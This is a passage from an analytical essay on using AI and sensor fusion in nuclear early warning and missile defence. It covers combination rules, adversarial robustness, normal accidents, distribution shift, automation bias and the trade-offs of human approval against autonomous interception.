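The American satellites and radars work on different physical principles, but their data must be combined at some point. In June 1980, a computer downstream of the sensors produced a false warning, and officers recognized it as false partly because they could look at the sensors' own reports. If a program on the faulty computer had already merged those reports, the officers would have had less to check the warning against.

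Copies of a report can also be mistaken for confirmation. Hayes explains that the American network sends the same warning data by a fast route and by a slower one more likely to survive an attack. A program then deletes the duplicates. If it missed a duplicate, one detection could look like two.

An ordinary accident can disable several systems at once. At Strategic Command's old headquarters, two water pipes burst in December 2010 and January 2011, causing significant outages and displacing staff for several days. The command moved to a new centre in 2018, and in March 2019 floods covered much of the surrounding air base. Accidents like these could remove the people and computers needed to compare satellite and radar reports, though they would not make both sensors report the same nonexistent missile.

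An enemy would try to create common causes of error on purpose. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) tested such an attack on the kind of software that self-driving cars use. Khan and Hasan altered camera and laser-scanner data so that both showed the same non-existent car or pedestrian, and the software accepted the false object in most of the simulated scenes. They inserted the false data directly rather than deceiving real sensors, so the experiment shows only that agreement between data sources can fool such software. Deceiving a satellite and a radar thousands of kilometres apart in the same way would be far harder.

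### A rule that makes the unlikely certain

Software that combines sensor readings needs a mathematical rule, and a badly chosen rule can produce an answer that neither sensor supports. The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who also discussed the theory behind the rule in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986).

In Dempster-Shafer theory, each source divides belief among the possible explanations. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their figures, discarding combinations that contradict each other, and scaling up the rest to total 1.

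Zadeh's example involved two doctors who disagreed about a diagnosis. The table applies it to missile warning, with figures from *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*:

| Explanation | Satellite | Radar | Multiplied | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile attack | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reflected sunlight | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Space launch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |

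Both sensors give a space launch a low probability, yet the rule makes it certain because it discards the contradictions, which account for 99 per cent of the total. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory, points out that the answer is the same however small a probability both sensors give the space launch. If each gave it only one chance in 1,000, the rule would still make it certain.

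*DSmT*, another paper on the rival theory, mentions Rolf Haenni's objection that the example is misleading, and replies that he solved a modified version of it. Haenni has a point, because the problem comes mostly from the zeros. A zero means that the sensor rules out an explanation completely. If both sensors were infallible, a space launch really would be the only possibility left.

No real sensor is infallible, so suppose each one assigns a 1 per cent chance to the explanation it had ruled out and lowers its figure for a space launch to 9 per cent. Dempster's rule now gives about 34 per cent for an attack, 34 per cent for sunlight and 31 per cent for a space launch, which is a reasonable summary of a serious disagreement. Engineers can avoid the absurd result by never letting a sensor report zero, but it is worrying that a change of one percentage point matters so much.

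Other rules keep the disagreement visible. The mathematician Ronald Yager's rule assigns 1 per cent to a space launch and the other 99 per cent to "don't know", as *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* explains. A rule by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assigns 81 per cent to "attack or sunlight" without choosing between them. This second rule seems more useful to a warning crew, because it shows them what to check next.

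Dezert and Smarandache's *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* also describes cases in which two sources contradict each other completely. Dempster's rule then requires dividing zero by zero and gives no answer. A program that stops with an error at that point may be safer than one that reports a confident guess, as long as the crew know what the error means. The software in real warning systems is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which rule it uses.

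### More sensors and better fusion

Advocates can reply that all these problems have known remedies. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* reports that many scholars who think AI could destabilise relations between nuclear powers also accept that it might improve early warning. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list greater confidence in warnings among the possible benefits of commercial technology.

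The simplest remedy is to buy more sensors. According to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), the Pentagon plans at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, for missile warning and tracking among other uses. With so many viewing angles, a reflection like the one in 1983 should rarely fool the whole network. GAO warns that the Pentagon has overestimated how ready some of the technology is and may deliver it late. Each satellite needs replacing after about five years, which is expensive but gives engineers regular chances to correct faults.

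Hundreds of infrared satellites are still one kind of sensor. If they share software or a design weakness, adding more of them gives little protection against a common-cause failure. Adding a few sensors that work differently might give more.

Another remedy is software that learns how far to trust each sensor. *ReSUL* (2026) describes several methods, including some that give less weight to conflicting evidence and one trained partly on labels of how clean a camera is. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that one such program, which labels a car's or robot's surroundings, lost only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy when a sensor failed, compared with about 5 for an earlier program. The paper also found that adding a damaged sensor can give worse results than using one good sensor alone.

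But software does not learn this automatically. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five programs that combine a car's camera with its radar. The mildest version of one kind of motion blur cut the accuracy of the two object detectors by 20 and 14 per cent, while removing 70 per cent of the radar's data cut it by less than 3 per cent.

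The second result arose largely because the programs relied on the camera and gave the radar little weight, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. In practice, the programs were close to having only one sensor. Zhou, Wu and their co-authors recommend that such programs estimate each sensor's reliability and check whether the sensors agree. Engineers could run the same test on missile-warning software by degrading each sensor's data in turn and measuring how much the output changes.

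It would be harder to teach the software how sensors behave in an attack. The two-sensor calculation needs four error rates. Two describe days without an attack, and years of recordings can supply those. By 2000, Forden and colleagues note, Russia had more than 15 years of satellite data on natural events. The other two describe a real attack, including how often an enemy would blind the radar. Recordings cannot supply these, so learning from experience can improve them much less.

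Fusion can also undermine dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom report that Chinese researchers want AI to merge data from many sensors into one verdict, partly for speed. China has both satellites and radars, but leaders who see only a merged score of 83 per cent cannot tell whether both gave weak evidence of a missile or one gave very strong evidence while the other detected nothing. Richter and Tom think China probably has no firm two-sensor rule, although they stress that much of the evidence is indirect.

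Using separate programs to assess the satellite and radar data would avoid this. Leaders could see both assessments beside the merged one, along with how far the two conflict. The merged assessment would still help in tracking missiles and aiming interceptors, and the separate ones would let leaders check one sensor against the other.

### What it costs to wait

The most cautious rule is to wait whenever the sensors conflict. If the attack is real, how much harm the rule does depends on what the country loses by waiting.

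Launch on warning leaves little time to resolve a disagreement between sensors. In Blair's timetable, the president's deadline comes two to seven minutes after the radars detect the missiles. Sankaran notes that some missiles could arrive in as little as eight minutes, before the briefing in Blair's timetable would have ended. A Soviet leader in 1983 who insisted on radar confirmation would have given up the extra 15 minutes of warning that the satellites were supposed to provide.

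Suppose that launching by mistake would be *M* times as bad as waiting during a real attack. Launching is then the less harmful choice only if the chance of an attack is greater than:

*M* ÷ (*M* + 1).

If a mistaken launch would be ten times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, leaders should wait unless an attack is more than 91 per cent likely. If it would be 100 times as bad, the figure is 99 per cent. In either case they should wait whether the chance of an attack is 33 or 83 per cent, so whether the enemy has blinded the radar does not affect the decision to launch. A mistaken launch is roughly this much worse than waiting for a country with submarines that can retaliate later.

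A country that fears losing its whole arsenal may think that waiting during a real attack would be about as bad as launching by mistake. Its threshold for launching would then be 50 per cent, which lies between 33 and 83 per cent, so whether it started a nuclear war could depend on an analyst's guess about the radar. Better sensors would help such a country, but it might gain more from submarines or mobile missiles that could survive an attack, because it could then wait without risking its whole arsenal.

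The threshold for firing interceptors is much lower. If wasting an interceptor is a hundredth as bad as failing to fire at a real warhead, firing makes sense when the chance of an attack is above about 1 per cent. The same conflicting reports could therefore justify launching interceptors immediately while the president waits for more evidence before considering retaliation.

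## Which kinds of unpredictability remain after refinement

Critics often call strategic defence irreducibly unpredictable. For example, a country deciding whether to launch may have to guess whether an enemy has blinded its radar, and more sensor data will not settle the question. This unpredictability has four sources: random faults, facts nobody has discovered yet, an enemy who chooses the attack after studying the defence, and unforeseen interactions among many closely linked parts. Refinement reduces some of these far more than others.

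### Chance and ignorance

Random faults are the easiest to deal with. Nobody can predict when a particular chip will fail, but engineers can measure how often such chips fail and install spares. As with independent sensors, each spare makes a total failure much rarer, until most of the remaining risk comes from causes that could disable the chip and its spares together.

In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, a late Cold War essay, Bracken judged that a single failure had become much less likely over the previous 25 years to start a nuclear war, because each new layer of the warning system had added more checks.

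Study can also reduce ignorance, at least about nature. In 1960 a new American warning radar picked up reflections from the Moon, and NORAD briefly believed that Soviet missiles were on their way. Once engineers know what the Moon looks like on radar, that knowledge remains useful, because the Moon's reflections do not change in response to what engineers learn. More data, better simulation and AI that searches old recordings for odd signals should all help.

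Engineers can even protect people against accidents whose causes they have not discovered. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. Submarines that can retaliate later similarly protect a country that receives a false alarm, because its leaders can wait without knowing what caused the alarm.

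Ignorance about another government's intentions is harder to reduce, partly because nobody can check whether an estimate is right. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so the agents filled the system with bogus reports. More such data could only have made the estimate worse.

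### An enemy who studies the defence

Suppose a program that sorts warheads from decoys is right 95 per cent of the time against four tested types of decoy and 60 per cent of the time against a fifth. Its average is:

(4 × 95 + 60) ÷ 5 = 88 per cent.

That figure would apply if the attacker picked decoys at random. An attacker who knows the program's weakness will use only the fifth type, and the program will then be right 60 per cent of the time.

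The average can therefore improve while the defence gets no better against an informed attacker. If engineers raised the program's accuracy on the first four types from 95 to 99 per cent, the average would rise to about 91 per cent, but the attacker would still use the fifth. Raising the fifth type to 95 per cent would help much more. The attacker would then look for a sixth type, and the Pentagon's simulated missiles already lag behind real ones.

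Published accuracy figures are often averages. According to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, Rhombus Power's forecasting product Ambient made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 (78 per cent) right. If 32 of those predictions had concerned preparations for a nuclear attack, getting all 32 wrong would have lowered the product's overall score by only a tenth of a percentage point.

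The defender can look for its own weak spots before an attacker does by varying its simulated decoys, as the Pentagon's testers suggest, and AI can speed up that search. The attacker can run the same kind of search and needs only one decoy that works. But the attacker usually has to guess how the defence's secret software will respond, and the best decoy may be too heavy or expensive to use.

The defender can also be unpredictable on purpose. Suppose one sorting program is right 95 per cent of the time against balloons and 60 per cent against metal cones, and a second program has the opposite strengths. If the attacker knows which program is running, he can use the decoy it handles worse, and accuracy is 60 per cent. If the defender chooses the program by a secret coin toss before the battle, expected accuracy is 77.5 per cent against either decoy. This gain requires no new data, but it disappears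 if a spy learns the result of the toss or the attacker finds a decoy that fools both programs.

High average accuracy can hide strange errors. Tamburrini describes experiments in which researchers altered images in ways people would hardly notice. Image-recognition programs then mistook school buses for ostriches, and models of turtles for rifles. Doing this to a missile defence would be harder, because the attacker would have to build the change into a physical object and make it show up correctly in the sensor's data. But the experiments show that a deliberate search can find errors that ordinary testing would almost never turn up.

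Enemy adaptation is mostly a problem for interception. An enemy planning a real attack wants to hide warheads or blind radars, and has little reason to fake an attack that might bring a nuclear strike on its own cities. Horowitz mentions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that a third party might fake one. Enemy adaptation therefore seems a stronger objection to relying on a shield than to using AI to reduce ordinary false alarms.

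### Accidents without a broken part

Some accidents happen even though nothing has failed and nobody has attacked. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a brief, expected signal. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications.

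In another of Leveson's examples, a Navy pilot followed a test plan by aiming a dummy missile at the aircraft in front and firing. The software detected an antenna between the dummy and the target, so it selected a missile in a better position, which was live.

Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. As Dulac and colleagues explain it, some systems will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent, because they meet two conditions:

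- **Interactive complexity.** The parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand.
- **Tight coupling.** A change in one part rapidly affects others, which leaves little time or slack for anyone to step in.

By "normal" Perrow meant that such accidents follow from the nature of the system. They may still be very rare.

Strategic defence meets the first condition at least some of the time. Bracken describes the night of 5 November 1956, when Britain and France were attacking Egypt, Hungary was in revolt and Moscow was threatening London and Paris. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets were in fact swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president, the bomber had a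 mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster at the White House reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes.

Each report had an innocent explanation, but four at once looked like a pattern. Bracken thought wider sensor coverage would make such coincidences more common. Better sensors would also have identified the swans sooner, so it is not obvious which effect is larger.

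Whether the defence is tightly coupled depends a great deal on policy. In June 1980 a small fault spread quickly when a faulty chip caused an airborne command post to take off from Hawaii, thousands of miles away. But the larger false alarm of November 1979 left some slack. *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004), which reproduces a summary of Perrow's book, reports that officers suspected an error within two minutes and confirmed it after six, while preparing a counterstrike against a submarine-launched attack would have taken ten. A country that has put its forces on high alert and intends to launch on warning has very little slack and fits Perrow's description best, whereas one that waits for nuclear explosions before retaliating has far more than the officers had in 1979.

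### How far engineers can untangle the parts

Simulation can expose many dangerous combinations in advance. Suppose a defence has 1,000 parts or conditions that can each go slightly wrong, and a computer tests 1,000 combinations a second. The time needed grows quickly:

| Things going wrong together | Combinations | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 166 million | 2 days |
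| 4 | 41 billion | 16 months |
| 5 | 8 trillion | 260 years |

A thousand computers would finish the tests in the last row in about three months, and AI could pick out the suspicious combinations to test first. Computing can therefore reduce this kind of unpredictability considerably, but only for conditions, such as the presence of swans, that someone has thought to list.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson also consider Perrow too pessimistic because engineers can remove unnecessary parts from a system and loosen the links between those that remain. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, so that there is time to correct a mistake before it causes harm. Perrow saw that adding safety devices, by contrast, makes a system more complicated and can cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan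 for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

The same paper weakens some of the optimists' best evidence, the good record of aircraft carriers. Carriers have slack in peacetime because they can send planes to land elsewhere, as the *Carl Vinson* did, but a warning centre cannot divert incoming missiles. The carriers' record is therefore weak evidence about tightly coupled systems.

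Complexity does not explain every accident. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the failure at Dhahran was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the Patriot's clock error and had already written a correction. It attributes the failure to a purchasing process in which soldiers try the software only after the main decisions are fixed. An engineering psychologist recalled that an insect landing on one early Patriot interface could change the settings. The Army put the interface into service anyway because it had already spent the money.

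*Machine Failing* proposes building software in short cycles and letting soldiers try each version. Leveson thinks it is dangerous to start building a safety-critical system before engineers have specified what it must do, and would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. Early trials seem right for a display that tired people must read, but Leveson's caution seems right for the rules that prevent an unauthorised launch.

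### Two automated systems reacting to each other

An engineer can simplify one country's defence but has no control over its rival's. In April 1978 two Soviet submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast. In response, the United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft. Soviet satellites or other sensors apparently detected this almost at once, and the submarines soon moved away. Bracken worried that in a crisis each side might treat the other's precaution as a threat and respond with a larger precaution of its own.

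A hypothetical example shows why testing one side's system would not reveal the danger. Suppose an American program answers any rise in Russian readiness with a rise 0.8 times as large, and a Russian program answers any American rise with one 1.2 times as large. Each full round multiplies the disturbance by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so after 100 rounds only about 2 per cent of the original disturbance is left.

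If the Russian figure is 1.3 instead, each round multiplies the disturbance by 1.04. After 100 rounds it would be about 50 times as large, unless something stopped it. The American program is the same in both cases and looks stable when tested alone. Its engineers would need to know the Russian figure to tell the two cases apart, but Russia keeps that figure secret and may change it.

Speed determines how long people have to notice. At one round a day, diplomats would have more than three months before the fiftyfold increase, but at one round a second they would have less than two minutes.

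In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another sent stock prices tumbling. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that military AI systems could escalate a conflict in a similar way. Markets responded to the crash with circuit breakers, which automatically suspend trading in a stock when its price swings too far. The Center sees these as a promising model for the military, but Scharre is doubtful because an exchange can stop trading for everyone, while nobody can pause a war for all sides.

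One country could still limit its own system. If the American program could not raise readiness without a person's approval, the automatic loop would stop there whatever the Russian program did. But a government may fear losing during the delay. Horowitz expects countries to take fewer risks of this kind with AI if they are confident their nuclear forces would survive a first strike.

### Conditions outside the training data

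A learned program can also meet conditions unlike those it learned from. Distribution shift is a difference between the data an AI system was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three forms, which would look quite different in missile warning:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs change but their meaning does not. For example, a satellite might see a familiar missile through unusual clouds.
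- **Label shift:** the mix of cases changes. In a crisis, more of the alarms may be real. Engineers can correct for this with the base-rate arithmetic if someone supplies a good estimate of the new rate.
- **Concept shift:** the same measurement comes to mean something else. An enemy who fits warheads with collars so that they slow down like decoys causes this deliberately.

More data helps if it comes from the new conditions in which a program will be used. Without such data, the program's behaviour can be hard to predict. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested AI models that predict how physical systems evolve, using conditions that differed from the training conditions in two ways. The errors rose sharply, stayed about the same or even fell, depending on the type of change and the equations involved. A warning program that worked well against faster missiles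 might therefore work badly against more decoys, so engineers would have to test both.

Conditions can also change during a battle. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control programs, separates changes made before a task begins from those introduced while the robot is working, because a program might handle one and not the other. A missile defence tested only with a radar missing from the start might likewise fail if it lost the radar partway through an attack.

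*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that improving the model alone cannot solve the problem for general-purpose AI. It proposes agents, which can take actions as well as give answers. In missile warning, an agent that detected an unfamiliar object could point another radar at it. That seems sensible if another radar is available and there are a few minutes in which to use it.

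### Scharre's argument and the models of 2026

Scharre made the best-known version of the distribution-shift objection in a 2025 debate, reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. "Humans can flexibly respond to novel conditions, and AI can't," he said. He argued that AI is likely to fail catastrophically in a nuclear crisis, because it does badly outside its training data and nobody has data from a nuclear war. Before that, it might perform well through years of peace and win people's trust.

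His opponent was Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, who wanted AI to recognise patterns and work out flight paths to give leaders more time. They were partly discussing different tasks. A missile obeys the same laws of motion in war as in a test, so there is plenty of relevant data for calculating its path, but not for estimating whether Russia intends to attack.

Scharre's general statement about AI was roughly right when he made it but is now out of date. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, puts AI models into small game worlds without telling them the rules or the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 worlds without instructions, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September,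 according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent with a special test set-up, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

These scores are hard to achieve because the benchmark compares the number of actions a model takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players, and squares the ratio. A model that solved everything but needed a quarter more actions than that person would score only 64 per cent. The best general models can adapt to some kinds of novelty about as well as capable people.

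How reliably they do so is less clear. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a model that did three times as well once the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and compress its record of the game. The same model had already solved a famous open problem in mathematics, so great ability in one area did not guarantee even moderate ability in another. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over the previous version on a private set of puzzles. It did worse than its predecessor on one puzzle that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

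The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an error that earlier models made in spring 2026. They mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout because of a loose visual resemblance, then wasted their moves on the wrong theory. This error would be especially dangerous in a warning centre. People make it too, as in 1995, when a Russian radar crew saw a research rocket that resembled a Trident missile.

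The games also differ from a nuclear crisis. A player learns the rules by trial and error, but a president cannot test Russia's reactions by launching missiles. The games have no opponent who studies the player and then redesigns the game. The progress has also been in large general models. It does not make a small classifier that sorts radar tracks more adaptable, so Scharre's warning still applies fully to that classifier.

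Scharre was more careful on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Asked whether a modern AI model might have judged as well as Petrov did in 1983, he said, "They might, maybe," and asked how reliably. The progress of 2026 has not answered that question, because nobody has a collection of real nuclear crises on which to test a model's reliability. He was more favourable to an AI adviser that looks for reasons to think an alarm is false, much as Sankaran had proposed.

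### The claim about inference

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, go further than Scharre. They argue that command in war requires abduction, while machine learning relies on induction, and that more data or computing power cannot turn induction into abduction. Induction means generalising from many cases. If a thousand past flashes came from sunlight, the next one probably will too. Abduction means finding the best explanation for a few clues. Petrov used abduction when he decided that a faulty satellite explained a warning of five missiles better than an American decision to start a war did.

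The difference is real, but a program trained by induction is not necessarily limited to induction. Training adjusts the program until it does well on its tasks, and if some of those tasks require good explanations, it may learn to produce them. ARC-AGI-3 is close to a direct test of this ability, since a player must guess hidden rules from a handful of observations. In one puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. Familiarity with similar puzzles may have helped it, but experience also helps human commanders form hypotheses.

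Hunter and Bowen wrote about "narrow" AI and regarded general AI as science fiction. Their argument still has some force against narrow systems that only match patterns, but it now looks wrong as a claim about what machine learning can ever do. It would be easier to defend the weaker claim that a plausible explanation in war may be false and that commanders often cannot test it before they must act, which limits people as much as machines.

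### How high the floor is

Suppose refinement can never remove some part of the risk. That part sets a floor, and the fallibility objection is sometimes presented as if a floor made refinement pointless. The arithmetic shows otherwise. If the chance of disaster is *p* every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

The last column of this table gives the chance of going 65 years without a disaster, which is roughly how long the United States has used radar to watch for missiles.

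| Chance of disaster each year | At least one in 100 years | None in 65 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 99% |

Cutting the annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would turn a probable disaster this century into an unlikely one. If even perfect refinement could not lower the annual risk below 0.8 per cent, the century's risk would fall only from 63 to 55 per cent. That reduction would still be worth a great deal of money, but the result would not be safe.

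So the dispute is about how much risk would remain after refinement, and the historical record does little to settle it. Sixty-five years without an accidental nuclear war would be less than twice as likely at an annual risk of 0.01 per cent as at 1 per cent. Someone with good reasons to believe either figure could go on believing it after looking at the record.

Analysts can measure parts of the risk by counting false alarms and checking whether new software reduces them. They cannot measure how often a president would believe a convincing false alarm in a severe crisis, or how two secret automated systems would react to each other. Critics who say the remaining risk is too high and advocates who say it is low enough therefore both lack the measurements to support their claims.

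The floor also depends on decisions unrelated to sensors or software. If half of a 1 per cent annual risk came from unforeseen interactions among forces ready to launch on warning, better detectors might not reduce that half at all, but waiting for confirmed explosions before retaliating could remove most of it.

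## Human checks and the risks taken with a trusted system

Even with better sensors and software, it remains an open question whether a person must approve what the machine recommends. Advocates of these improvements tend to treat human approval as a reason not to worry much about the machine's remaining errors, while critics tend to treat it as the safeguard that automation threatens. Both assume that the person would notice the errors in time.

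### Three levels of control

Hawley sets out the usual terms in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He is an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot and other Army air defences for more than 35 years.

- **Approval before action**, or "in the loop": the system does nothing until a person agrees.
- **Supervision with power to stop**, or "on the loop": the system acts by itself unless a person intervenes.
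- **Full autonomy**: the system acts and nobody can intervene.

The Patriot missile system can run in semi-automatic mode, in which it will not fire until an operator authorises the shot, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. The difference matters most when the operator is confused, distracted or cut off, because doing nothing prevents a shot in semi-automatic mode but permits one in automatic mode.

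### Whether people catch the machine's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make people doubt it. An operator might act on a false alarm because it came from the computer, or overlook a real attack because the computer gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

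Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

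People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people who knew somewhat more and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. A little knowledge therefore seems to increase reliance on AI, while a lot seems to reduce it. But changing an answer was sometimes right. Participants had got only about 53 per cent of their practice rounds right, with two answers to choose from, so many had little reason to trust their own judgement.

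Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all trials, including those with correct advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent and the public in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, the estimates were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

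This is encouraging because it suggests that training can reduce automation bias. The comparison is imperfect, since the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, although the estimates allow for that. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the experiment could not test whether people overlook a threat when the machine gives no warning.

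Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust the larger problem. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis apparently counts people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. It includes 516 trials, nearly all of the roughly 520 easier trials that the cadets must have completed with AI advice.

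The way a system asks for approval can also affect how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure for each suggestion they rejected missed more errors. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment and adds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the display and how accountable people are for their decisions.

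Judging a missile warning is very different from reading a company report, but the result suggests that confirming an alarm should take as much effort as rejecting it. If an officer can confirm an alarm by pressing one key but must write a justification to reject it, some officers will confirm alarms they doubt.

An earlier example assumed that a crew would reject four out of every five false reports from a program. If they trusted the program so much that they rejected only one in five, the human check would still exist, but four times as many false reports would get through.

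### Why Patriot crews supervised poorly

The Army asked for help after the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003, which did not surprise Hawley. In 1992 he had warned in a paper about the Army's plan to rely on the Patriot's automatic mode. The designers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American defence against nuclear missiles, which largely fought by itself once someone had authorised it. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for Safeguard, which would have fired at the edge of space during a nuclear war. The Patriot works lower down, among many friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another.

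The crews had to watch a system that was usually right. Major General Michael Vane, who requested the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People's attention fades when nothing happens for hours, and they then need time to work out what is going on before they can tell whether the machine is wrong. They also lose skills they no longer practise. Simulators can help, but trainers find it hard to reproduce the extreme situations in which the operator matters most.

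The Army made these problems worse. It trusted the automatic mode more because of the Patriot's reputation after the 1991 war, and then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

An extra manual step did not solve the problem. After the first shootdown, some units kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire without a second look. A commander who only wanted to prepare then ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently not knowing or remembering that in automatic mode they would fire at once. This led to the second shootdown. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes Weapon Safe, a feature the Army later added that requires the operator to consent to each shot. This is much clearer than having the operator change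 a setting that happens to permit firing.

Designers share the blame. *Machine Failing* quotes the US Navy's review of a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the destroyer *John McCain*. The review found that designers tend to add automation without considering how it affects operators trained on older equipment. Hawley similarly complains that engineers automate every function they can and leave the rest to people.

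Early-warning crews have a similar job and wait even longer for a real attack. They currently get practice by sorting through false tracks. The Space Force's AI filter would save them much of that work, but it would also remove much of the practice that helps them notice when the filter is wrong.

### The case for letting machines decide

A human veto does not guarantee restraint. People also raise false alarms and shoot down friendly aircraft, and they sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Machine Failing* attributes the accident partly to the way the Navy acquired and developed the software.

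Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary for research at the Pentagon, argued in August 2025 that Golden Dome leaves no room for a human decision. She said in a public discussion, transcribed in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* (2025), that the timelines require "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control". Many sensors would have to guide many interceptors at once while the enemy jammed their communications and fed them false data. No command centre would have a complete picture of the battle, so a person there could not sensibly approve each shot.

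Porter's example is an interceptor chasing a hypersonic missile, which manoeuvres at very high speed. The interceptor has less than about seven seconds between its last outside update and the moment when it must find the target with its own sensor. This shows that nobody could guide the interceptor by hand at the end of its flight. That is less than Porter suggests, because a person could still have decided whether to launch it.

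Her point about numbers is more convincing. Despite his doubts about the Patriot, Hawley agrees that defending against a large missile attack requires near-autonomous operation, because operators who checked every shot would be overwhelmed.

According to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025), Dan Wald of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton has proposed a compromise in which AI recommends shots and people move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which could cut a crew from about a dozen to two. But those two people would be watching a machine do nearly all the work, which is the kind of job that Patriot crews did badly.

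### What a veto costs in seconds

How much a delay for human approval matters depends on when the interceptor has to fire. Suppose an enemy missile burns for 180 seconds, satellites need 60 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor in orbit travels at 4 kilometres a second. An interceptor that fires immediately has 120 seconds to reach the missile and can travel 480 kilometres. If a person takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, it can travel only 360 kilometres.

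The area an interceptor can cover depends on the square of that distance:

(360 ÷ 480)² ≈ 0.56, or 56 per cent.

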